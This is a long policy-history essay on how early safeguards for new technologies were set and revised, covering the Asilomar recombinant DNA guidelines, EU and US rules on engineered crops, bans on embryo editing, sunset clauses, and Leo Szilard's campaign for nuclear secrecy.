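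Researchers found some infectious material when they used a bacterial virus, phage lambda, in place of a plasmid. Lambda particles with one copy of the polyoma DNA did not infect mice when injected, but those with two copies joined end to end could. A mouse cell can probably recover one complete ring of viral DNA from two joined copies. Even these particles were many times less infectious than polyoma itself. The recombinant version therefore carried a far lower risk of polyoma infection than the natural virus, which laboratories already handled.

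Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, argued in *Nature* that the results had not settled all the risks, since some of the combinations were infectious. They were right that one virus could not represent every hazard. For example, the experiment did not test a bacterium that made a toxin, which could do harm without infecting animal cells. But it was a severe test of the fear that had started the controversy, and the result was reassuring.

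### Why the rules could be relaxed

The first relaxation came in December 1978, about ten weeks before Martin and Rowe's main results appeared in *Science*. Four more followed in less than four years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH eased rules that it now considered unnecessarily restrictive, and added a formal procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Many experiments with K-12 needed less physical containment, and many researchers had to notify only a local safety committee |
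| November 1980 | More host cells qualified for lower containment, and notification became simpler |
| July 1981 | NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | NIH simplified the remaining rules but kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded |

Johnson estimates that about 80 per cent of studies used K-12, so most of the field went from strict rules to almost none in five years. In 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, proposed going further and making the guidelines voluntary. The committee rejected the idea and voted 17 to 3 for the version that took effect in April 1982.

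The rules were easy to change partly because they were conditions of funding, not laws. Under the 1978 procedure, NIH published a proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, the committee discussed it in public, and the director decided, without needing Congress to act. In 1977 and 1978, committees in both houses of Congress had approved bills to regulate the research, but neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Maxine Singer, another of the Asilomar organisers, wrote in 1976 that she and her colleagues were trying to stop legislation because it "would be inflexible". A law could, however, have left the details to an agency.

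The committee also had the expertise to judge new evidence. Everyone had expected revision from the start, and the 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year, so the committee could relax a rule without admitting a mistake. The biologists had announced their doubts at the beginning, so they had less reason than Collingridge's planners to play down doubts later.

The rules were also relaxed because the scientists who had to obey them wanted looser rules, and some of those scientists sat on the committee. Rowe was a member while he helped run the polyoma study. In December 1978, NIH broadened the committee by adding 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

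So the history shows that NIH could loosen its rules easily, but not that it would have noticed a harm in time to tighten them. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complains that no programme checked whether the organisms were infecting laboratory workers. By 1980 companies were also investing in the technology, and in June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that they could patent engineered organisms. Berg thought the prospect of commercial products ended interest in a ban. If a serious hazard had appeared in 1985, the committee would have faced an industry with much more to lose than the scientists at Asilomar had.

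### The five tests

Grace judged that the predicted dangers were close to non-existent. Grace's publisher, MIRI, noted that nobody had separately vetted the report's conclusions, but this one is widely accepted. Researchers have since made an enormous number of recombinant organisms without any known outbreak.

Scientists still disagree about whether the fears were reasonable in 1975. In September 1974, Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, had argued that similar combinations of DNA must arise constantly in nature, including in the human gut. He reasoned that if they gave bacteria an advantage, they would already be common, so laboratory versions were unlikely to spread and would endanger only the people who worked with them. This was a good argument, and biologists later found that microbes do take up foreign DNA all the time. But it was less convincing for combinations that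 nature might rarely produce, such as a bacterium carrying most of a monkey virus's DNA.

The participants at Asilomar might also have made better estimates if more of them had studied infectious disease. Boyer recalled that they arrived "not knowing much about microbiology, infectious diseases and so on". Two years later, the specialists at Falmouth reached a more confident answer, largely from what they already knew about how bacteria cause illness. Asking them earlier would have been an easy way to reduce the uncertainty.

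The plan was probably still good in expectation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the delays and new equipment cost $100 million, that an epidemic would have cost $100 billion, and that the precautions would have prevented half of the harm. The precautions were worth paying for if the chance of an epidemic was above 0.2 per cent, and few people in 1975 could have ruled out a chance that high. The moratorium itself lasted only seven months, but James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and later opposed the restrictions, complained that he lost a couple of years in which he "just thought about regulations, not about science".

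The precautions did improve laboratory safety in ways that had little to do with recombinant DNA. Many of the researchers entering the field were biochemists who had never worked with dangerous microbes. They sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth, and students poured gallons of bacterial culture down the sink, which horrified more experienced microbiologists. The guidelines made the newcomers learn safer habits. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Grace that the greater emphasis on physical containment also helped with natural germs, which were more dangerous than any recombinant version. Baltimore, however, thinks concern about recombinant weapons probably drew attention away from natural ones.

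If the danger had been real, these habits and the weakened strains would have reduced it somewhat. It is much less clear that scientists would have stopped the research if it had looked too risky. They tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe. Pollack, who had raised the alarm about Berg's work, admitted he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work. A significant minority at Asilomar thought nobody should ever restrict science.

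### A poor precedent for very early action

The scientists at Asilomar were worried about experiments that they or their colleagues wanted to do within months, though people often cite the meeting as a model of foresight. Baltimore told Grace that the scientists spent little time on dangers five or more years away. He had not heard of anyone predicting the new technique before it appeared, and Grace found no sign of earlier preparation for it.

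The safety work came before recombinant DNA was in wide use, but when the technology's form was already largely known. Researchers would mostly put plasmids or viruses into *E. coli* K-12, so Curtiss knew which bacterium to weaken, and Martin and Rowe could make the feared organism and feed it to mice. The nanotechnologists at Monterey, who took these guidelines as their precedent, had no replicator to weaken or test.

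It also helped that the field was small, still involved few companies and depended largely on one funder. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can act on a speculative danger when the experiments are imminent and one organisation pays for most of them, but weak evidence about preparing for a technology still decades away.

### What the scientists left out

Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out two subjects, biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering. Krimsky objected that the agenda also ignored commercial uses, because it covered only the experiments that the participants wanted to do. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that Asilomar became a model in which a technology's developers define its problems and everyone else is expected to defer to them.

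The process also drew complaints. The organisers edited their statement after the vote and declined to publish at length the views of a working group that disagreed with them. Cohen, who voted against them, thought that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak.

Berg replied that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could address. Four days were barely enough to agree on laboratory safety, and the organisers regarded applications such as gene therapy as too distant to assess. Weapons also had their own treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The NIH committee relied on the treaty in 1982 when it decided against adding a ban on weapons work to the guidelines.

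This is a fair defence of the agenda, but the treaty gave less protection than the committee assumed. The Soviet Union had joined it while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history, in which its scientists used genetic methods to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The 1974 letter had asked researchers to put off this kind of work for fear of an accident. A meeting of molecular biologists could hardly have stopped a secret military programme, so adding weapons to the agenda might have changed little. Still, the good safety record of ordinary laboratories does not show that the technology had no dangerous uses.

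The public had more influence than the usual story suggests. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes self-policing by scientists as a small part of a much larger process. On the day NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. A review board made up mostly of non-scientists met twice a week that autumn. The research faced a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules that the city council would accept. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that allowed the research but went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring a city biohazards committee and regular inspections.

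Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, which is a strong counterexample to the fear that public control would drive the research away. It suggests that the scientists could have shared more of the decision with the public without losing much. It doesn't prove that the ordinance helped, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

Several of Asilomar's organisers attended another meeting 25 years later. According to Blue and Hogan, participants agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had become polarised and many scientists now had commercial interests.

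### Organisms meant for release

In 2025 Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute held a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. One of its five themes was organisms that people intend to release, such as engineered crops and microbes that clean up pollution. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of those discussions, says that the thinking behind the 1975 conference "fundamentally equated physical containment of engineered organisms with safety", and that such frameworks "no longer necessarily apply" to organisms designed to live in the open. The participants produced a series of reports on what might replace those frameworks.

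The 1976 guidelines had avoided the problem by banning release altogether. Their other safeguards would have been of little use to anyone who wanted to allow it, because maize has to grow in open fields and a microbe that dies outside the laboratory cannot clean up an oil spill. Regulators would need to know how an organism behaves in a field or a river, how far its genes travel, and whether anyone could remove it if it did harm. The gradual relaxation of the laboratory rules offers little help with the last question, because NIH could change a containment level with 30 days' notice but could not recall an organism that had spread.

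## Safeguards that became hard to change: engineered crops and embryos

In August 2003 a windstorm in Oregon carried seed and pollen out of fields where two companies were testing a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller. Some of the grass took root along irrigation canals, and it still grows wild in the area despite years of work to remove it. Regulators have good reason to be strict early with organisms like this, because later rules can't undo their escape.

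Early rules can become as entrenched as the technology they govern. European lawmakers defined genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in 1990. In 2018 the EU's highest court applied an updated version of that law to plants made with tools that did not exist in 1990, and the replacement will not apply until July 2028. Many governments also banned heritable changes to human embryos long before anyone could make them, and most of those bans remain.

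### Regulating the product or the process

Suppose two wheat plants survive the same weedkiller, one because breeders crossed it with a tolerant relative and the other because a laboratory inserted a gene. Under product-based regulation, officials use a plant's traits to decide what to examine, so they treat the two alike. Under process-based regulation, only the second needs special approval, because of how the laboratory made it.

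The United States chose product-based regulation in 1986. Its Coordinated Framework relied on existing laws and divided the work among three agencies. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) would look for risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food. In 1990 the European Community chose process-based regulation instead. It passed a new law covering organisms whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally, and required approval before their release.

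In practice the American rules also depended on the process. USDA could act only against plant pests, so its 1987 rules covered an engineered plant if a pest had supplied some of the DNA or helped to deliver it. These rules covered most early engineered crops because scientists usually inserted genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a soil microbe that causes plant tumours. A company could often avoid the rules by shooting the same gene in on tiny metal particles. In 2016 USDA decided it did not need to regulate a mushroom that a Pennsylvania scientist had edited to brown more slowly, because it contained no pest DNA.

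The pest test also limits what USDA can do about a plant that is a nuisance but not a pest. Once the department finds that a plant is not a pest, it has no authority to keep regulating it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). Federal control of the engineered grass that had spread in Oregon ended in 2017 after such a finding.

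### How an old law caught new plants

Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to cause many random mutations in seeds, and kept the few useful plants that resulted. European lawmakers exempted this method from the GMO rules, explaining in the 2001 version of the law that such techniques had a long safety record.

Gene editing can produce the same kinds of mutation on purpose. Scientists described the best-known tool, CRISPR, in 2012. It cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often leaves a small change there when it repairs the cut. A French farmers' union and several other groups argued in court that the old exemption should not cover plants made with newer methods. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared or been mostly developed since 2001.

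A plant with thousands of unknown mutations from radiation could therefore go on sale without GMO approval, while a plant with one chosen mutation needed a full assessment. The ruling was a reasonable reading of the law, since lawmakers had exempted methods with a long record and CRISPR had none. But the Commission could update only some of the law's technical annexes, not its list of exempt techniques, so even if gene editing built up a good record, lawmakers would have to pass new legislation to take account of it.

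Officials also struggled to enforce the rule. Laboratories cannot distinguish a gene-edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA, so an inspector who finds the mutation in imported grain may have no way to tell whether anyone broke the law.

### Europe's new law

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose own DNA scientists have edited, and plants with added DNA from species that breeders could have crossed them with. It treats a plant in "category 1" like a conventional one. An edited plant qualifies if it meets four conditions:

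- Each inserted or substituted stretch of DNA is at most 20 letters long. Deletions can be any length.
- No protein-coding sequence has more than three of these changes.
- The plant has at most 20 changes for each copy of its genome. Bread wheat has six copies and barley two, so wheat can have three times as many changes.
- The developers did not intend the plant to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide.

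Longer insertions can also qualify if they come from the breeders' gene pool and do not create new combinations by interrupting the plant's genes. All other plants within the law's scope are in "category 2" and need approval under somewhat adjusted GMO rules. Plants with genes from unrelated species remain under the old GMO rules.

Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the law on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then gene-edited plants remain subject to the old rules, and the Commission still has to decide what information applicants must provide. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note that the EU still has no equivalent route for farm animals or microorganisms.

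The law is a large but incomplete step towards product-based regulation. Its preamble states that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet a gene-edited herbicide-tolerant sunflower needs GMO approval, while a conventionally bred sunflower with the same trait does not.

### America's restored rules

American rules have also been hard to replace. USDA amended its 1987 regulations six times but did not rewrite them until 2020. The new version, the SECURE rule, exempted some plants that conventional breeders could have produced and screened others for plausible risks. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck it down because USDA had broken the law on how agencies make rules, and the older regulations took effect again.

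USDA is trying to loosen its rules for engineered organisms again. In May, it asked in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) whether it should stop distinguishing engineered from conventional organisms when it looks for plant pests. In June, it sent the White House an interim rule with new exemptions, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026), but it does not appear to have published the rule by the start of December. It was still using the old petition process in November, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026).

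Officials have found other ways to make the old process less burdensome. APHIS, the USDA agency that reviews engineered plants, used to study the environmental effects of approving each petition. It now argues that it does not have to, partly because Congress has excused agencies from such studies when they have no discretion over a decision.

### Safety, cost and delay

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than others. But it also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. USDA and several private foundations paid for the review. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion about safety in 2010, based on more than 130 research projects it had funded, involving over 500 research groups.

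Some of the underlying studies are less independent. In 2011, Diels and colleagues examined 94 papers on the health risks and nutritional value of engineered foods, and found that those with an industry-employed author were more likely to favour the product. Half of the papers listed no funding source. These findings are a good reason to discount any single company study, but the Commission's publicly funded projects reached much the same result.

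The good safety record also comes from crops that had been checked. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a Brazil nut gene to soya to make better animal feed. Researchers it funded tested blood from nine people allergic to Brazil nuts, and eight had antibodies that reacted to the new protein. The company abandoned the crop. This case supports testing whether new proteins trigger allergies, which officials can require under either kind of regulation.

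The best-known figures on cost come from the industry. CropLife International, which represents large pesticide and seed companies, commissioned a 2011 survey of six of them. The companies reported that bringing an engineered trait to market took an average of 13 years and cost $136 million, including $35 million to meet regulations. A similar survey for CropLife in 2022 put the total at $115 million, but the regulatory part had risen to $43 million and the time to 16.5 years. The companies have an interest in emphasising the burden, and the totals cover approvals in many countries, so they do not isolate the cost of the EU's rules.

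American reviews can be slow for much smaller developers as well. In August 2026, USDA deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). Its developers, at a public college in New York State, had applied more than six years earlier. USDA said that certain reviews under the SECURE rule took about 41 days on average. The comparison is rough, because a wild tree meant to spread through forests deserves more scrutiny than most crops. The wait also had one benefit, because in 2023 the developers learned that they had been testing a different line of tree from the one they thought. Finding this out after planting thousands of the trees would have been much worse.

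### Did the rules outlive their purpose?

Supporters of reform argue that lawmakers regulated the process in 1990 because they knew little about its risks, and that they should have revised the rules as the evidence came in. A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the new European law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Delay can also do harm. For example, farmers without a disease-resistant potato have to keep spraying fungicide.

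Opponents reply that the rules were always about more than toxicity. They let shoppers avoid engineered food, let organic farmers keep engineered crops out of their fields, and gave officials a record of what was growing where. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". In 2020, American grain traders had a related commercial worry that the SECURE rule would disrupt exports because foreign buyers might not know what they were getting.

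The traders had seen this happen in 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, an engineered maize that US regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled some 300 products, and Japan cut its purchases of American maize. Health officials tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink was the cause, but the episode was very expensive. The seed remained detectable in American grain for years.

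The reformers have the better argument about safety. If two plants have the same DNA, it makes no sense to require years of safety tests for only one of them. But whether shoppers should know how their food was bred is a separate question. Laboratories cannot reliably identify free-range eggs, yet the eggs carry a label because inspectors can check farms and paperwork. The EU could have dropped the safety assessment for category 1 plants and kept a label on the food. Instead, it chose to require the label only on seed and to list the plants in a public database.

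It is much harder to tell whether strict rules protected public trust. Europeans remained suspicious of engineered crops under some of the strictest rules in the world, which suggests that strictness did little to reassure them. They might have been even more hostile under weaker rules, but nobody can test that.

### Banning embryo editing before it was possible

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person could pass the change on to their children. Germany banned it in 1990, and the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights, followed in 1997, both before anyone could edit an embryo with any precision.

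Lawmakers had several reasons to act early. A mistake could harm a child who had not agreed to the risk and then pass to later generations. Researchers could find out whether the method was safe only by creating children with it. Many people also remembered the eugenics of the early twentieth century and feared that parents would one day choose traits other than health. A ban let lawmakers keep the choice open, preserving its option value, without giving up any existing benefit, because no patients, clinics or companies yet depended on the technique.

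Baylis and colleagues found that by 2020, 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted heritable editing in general.

China was among the countries with a ban, but its ban was in 2003 health ministry guidelines that carried only weak penalties. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls did not need the edit. The edit failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and at least one of the girls seems to have a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A third edited child was born in 2019.

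The ban did not prevent any of this. According to the Chinese court, He's team forged an ethics approval and had other men take the fathers' blood tests. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, and some objected privately, but none stopped him. The court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

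The bans probably did discourage people who wanted to work openly. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but would wait for official permission. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. Even an imperfect ban is useful, because each case it prevents spares a child the risks of editing.

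By 2025 the bans also stood in the way of companies. In October Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that it had considered working in countries where the law might allow births, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not attempt a pregnancy until it had established that the method was safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, set out to correct disease genes in embryos. In May 2025 three professional and industry groups in gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year international moratorium.

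### What held the rules in place

The NIH could relax its laboratory guidelines quickly because they were conditions of funding. To change a European law, the Commission has to propose a new one, and both Parliament and a large majority of governments have to accept it. Ordinary agency regulations can also be hard to loosen, and a court restored USDA's old rules after the agency had relaxed them. An agency that loosens a rule has to explain why its earlier reasons no longer apply, and opponents can sue if the explanation is poor.

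Definitions were another cause. A law that names a technique may cover later techniques its drafters never considered. This happened with embryos too. Since 2015 a clause in the annual US spending law has barred the FDA from considering any trial that uses embryos with heritable genetic changes. Its supporters were mainly worried about gene editing, but the wording also blocks mitochondrial donation, in which doctors replace the faulty energy-producing parts of an egg or embryo with healthy ones from a donor, because these parts have their own DNA, which girls later pass on. A New York doctor who wanted to use the method transferred the embryo in Mexico instead, and the baby was born in April 2016.

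People also built livelihoods around the rules. Organic farmers and "GMO-free" brands sell a distinction that the law defines. Large seed companies complain about the cost of approval, but that cost also keeps out smaller rivals. Some American scientists now defend the old system too. In *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the Weed Science Society of America urged USDA to keep separate oversight of engineered organisms, partly to protect trade and public trust. This is a kind of installed base, made up of contracts, labels and expertise rather than equipment.

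Public distrust came later than the European law but made it much harder to relax. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first large shipments of engineered soya reached Europe that autumn. Several governments soon refused to approve any new engineered crops, and the EU authorised none between 1998 and 2004. A politician who proposed weaker rules in those years would have been asking voters to trust the same kind of officials who had been wrong about beef.

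### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Lawmakers can try to keep a rule from becoming entrenched by adding a sunset clause, which makes the rule expire on a set date unless they renew it. A scheduled review is weaker because it requires someone to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force. Both have a mixed record on crops and embryos.

| Rule | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US bar on reviewing heritable embryo changes, 2015 | Expires every year | Congress kept renewing it, most recently for the 2026 budget year |
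| Dutch ban on creating embryos for research, 2002 | Due to lapse after about five years | A later government kept it |
| EU approval to grow MON810, an insect-resistant maize, 1998 | Renewal due after about ten years | The company applied in 2007; 15 years later the EU had not decided, and farmers were still growing it |
| French bioethics law, 1994 | Review within five years | Parliament revised it in 2004, 2011 and 2021, but kept the ban on heritable changes |
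| Australian laws on cloning and embryo research, 2002 | Independent review within three years | The review came on time, and Parliament relaxed the research rules in 2006 |

These are selected cases, but they suggest that an expiry date does little to end a rule when the people who made it still support it. The American clause came closest to lapsing in 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee put it back within weeks. Congress renews it as a small part of a huge spending bill, so there is seldom much debate about whether its wording is too broad. The deadline for MON810 had no force, because the old approval continued while officials considered the new one.

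Australia's review worked better, probably because an independent committee had to report by a fixed date and Parliament then had specific proposals to vote on. The review led to rule changes only where opinion had moved. Most of these countries had good reasons to keep their bans on edited babies, so renewing a rule isn't necessarily a failure.

Britain changed a rule without relying on an expiry date. When Parliament updated its embryo law in 2008, it kept the ban on altered embryos but let ministers propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. Scientists and the fertility regulator studied the method and consulted the public, and Parliament voted for the exception in 2015. By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births using the method. This worked because lawmakers could already name the likely exception, which they could not have done for CRISPR in 1990.

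The new European crop law combines several of these devices. The Commission can adjust the limits on the size and number of genetic changes unless Parliament or the governments object within two months. This power lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it. The arrangement is much closer to the NIH's procedure than anything in the 1990 law. But the Commission can use the power only to reflect new knowledge of what happens in nature or conventional breeding. If a category 1 plant proved harmful, officials would have to rely on emergency powers in general food and seed law.

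The wider review will take longer. The Commission must report on the law three to seven years after the first decision under it, then evaluate the law two or three years after the report. If the first decision comes in late 2028, the evaluation will begin between 2033 and 2038. Any new legislation would come after that. The last reform took eight years from the court's ruling to the final vote.

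## Preparations begun decades ahead: nuclear secrecy, quantum-safe encryption and mirror life

Lawmakers could ban embryo editing long before they knew how anyone would do it. Building a working defence against a danger many years off is harder, and few people have studied how often it has succeeded.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 possible cases, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and repairs for the Y2K computer bug. Its main author, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. A case scored well if people had acted long before a severe and unfamiliar danger, without much support from other scientists. It also scored well if the solution relied on a complicated prediction, had few other uses, and gave people little feedback on whether it was working.

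Timing counted for 20 of the 44 weighting points and lack of feedback for 10, so these two criteria largely determined the scores. The average score was 5.6. None of the leads scored higher than the benchmark, the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear weapons from Germany, which scored 7.24.

These ratings are subjective, and Korzekwa's high estimates were on average 80 per cent above the low ones. The highest-scoring lead, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's warning in 1945 that misuse of penicillin would make bacteria resistant. Scientists had already described a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin in 1940, and hospitals were finding resistant infections by the late 1940s, but AI Impacts places the warning more than twenty years before the first documented resistance. An action scored 9.6 for timing if it came twenty years early and 2.75 if it was not early, so an error of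 this size can move the total by about 3 points.

Feedback was more common than expected, even in cases that had seemed to offer almost none. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss could plan their mountain defences by watching other countries' wars.

The survey also measured how far ahead people had acted and how little feedback they had, not whether they succeeded. The Y2K repairs scored only 5.76, partly because the problem was easy to fix without starting long in advance. The results therefore suggest that people rarely prepare for distant dangers without feedback, but they don't show that such preparations usually fail. An older list, AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), has only four examples, all about nuclear weapons. Three are things Szilard did, and the fourth is a novel by H. G. Wells.

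### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron hit a nucleus and released two more neutrons, and each of those did the same, the number of reactions would double at every step. After 80 doublings, the chain reaction would have used up about half a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard did not know that uranium could sustain such a reaction, or whether anything could.

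Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. A patent normally makes an invention public, but British law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and ask for secrecy. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted in 1936. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the patent as an attempt to control how people used the idea. The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed by Grace in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), thinks Szilard mainly wanted to interest the British military. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's longer study of Szilard, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military.

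Other physicists had fair reasons to ignore him. The patent relied on a process nobody had observed, and some of its details were wrong. For example, it included a particle made of two neutrons, which is not stable. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he gave up too, writing to the Admiralty in December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled the withdrawal.

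The patent did little for anyone else, but the years of thinking behind it helped Szilard see at once what fission might lead to. He also had a plan ready, having proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described in his book 45 years later.

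### Asking physicists not to publish

In early 1939 the urgent question was how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and saw no need for secrecy. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Leo Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

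By March both men had detected the neutrons. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and the other American group working on the problem agreed, and Fermi reluctantly went along.

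In Paris, Frédéric Joliot refused to withhold his results. Weart writes that Joliot's team disliked secrecy, thought a bomb was many years off, and needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A garbled news report had persuaded them that the Americans were already releasing results. The official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*.

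On 22 April 1939, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction. The paper soon prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he held back his own paper on reactors. He did this partly as leverage, since he proposed telling the government that he would publish unless it acted. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for bombs. The plan nearly failed again in June, when two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process without seeing its importance.

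Gregory Breit, a physicist newly elected to the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send fission papers to his committee first. The journals would eventually print any withheld papers with their original dates. Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement.

Physicists rejected Szilard's call for secrecy in 1935, nearly accepted much the same idea in 1939 and adopted it in 1940. His persistence alone was not enough. By 1940 physicists knew that fission was real, German troops were overrunning France, and the request came from a member of the National Academy with the support of editors. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) finds such efforts rare and covers six cases, including this one and Asilomar. The conditions it lists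 as helpful include obvious danger, a small field, and support from established scientists and gatekeepers such as journals.

### What the secrecy changed

The strongest claim for the campaign concerns graphite. A natural-uranium reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low figure of 3.0 millibarns. He thought it absurd to hide the result, but his department head, George Pegram, asked him to. In 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured 9.2 millibarns for German graphite, and the Germans turned to heavy water. In 1976 Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

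Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt this. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data:

| Material | Absorption, wartime value | Absorption, corrected | Impurities, as equivalent boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 parts per million |
| Graphite made for Fermi's 1942 reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 parts per million |
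| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | – |

Bothe was right that German graphite was impractical. Boron absorbs neutrons very strongly, and the Americans kept most of it out of their graphite mainly by finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. In 1939 Werner Heisenberg had predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns, so Fermi's figure would have confirmed what the Germans already hoped. It might have made them look harder for purer graphite, but they would still have needed the raw material.

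Turner's paper may have been a more valuable secret, because it described an easier route to a bomb. But according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility and pressed Moscow harder to act.

MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have had little practical effect because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein also doubts the importance of the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The letter led to a small research committee, but he thinks a British report in 1941 did far more to start the American bomb programme.

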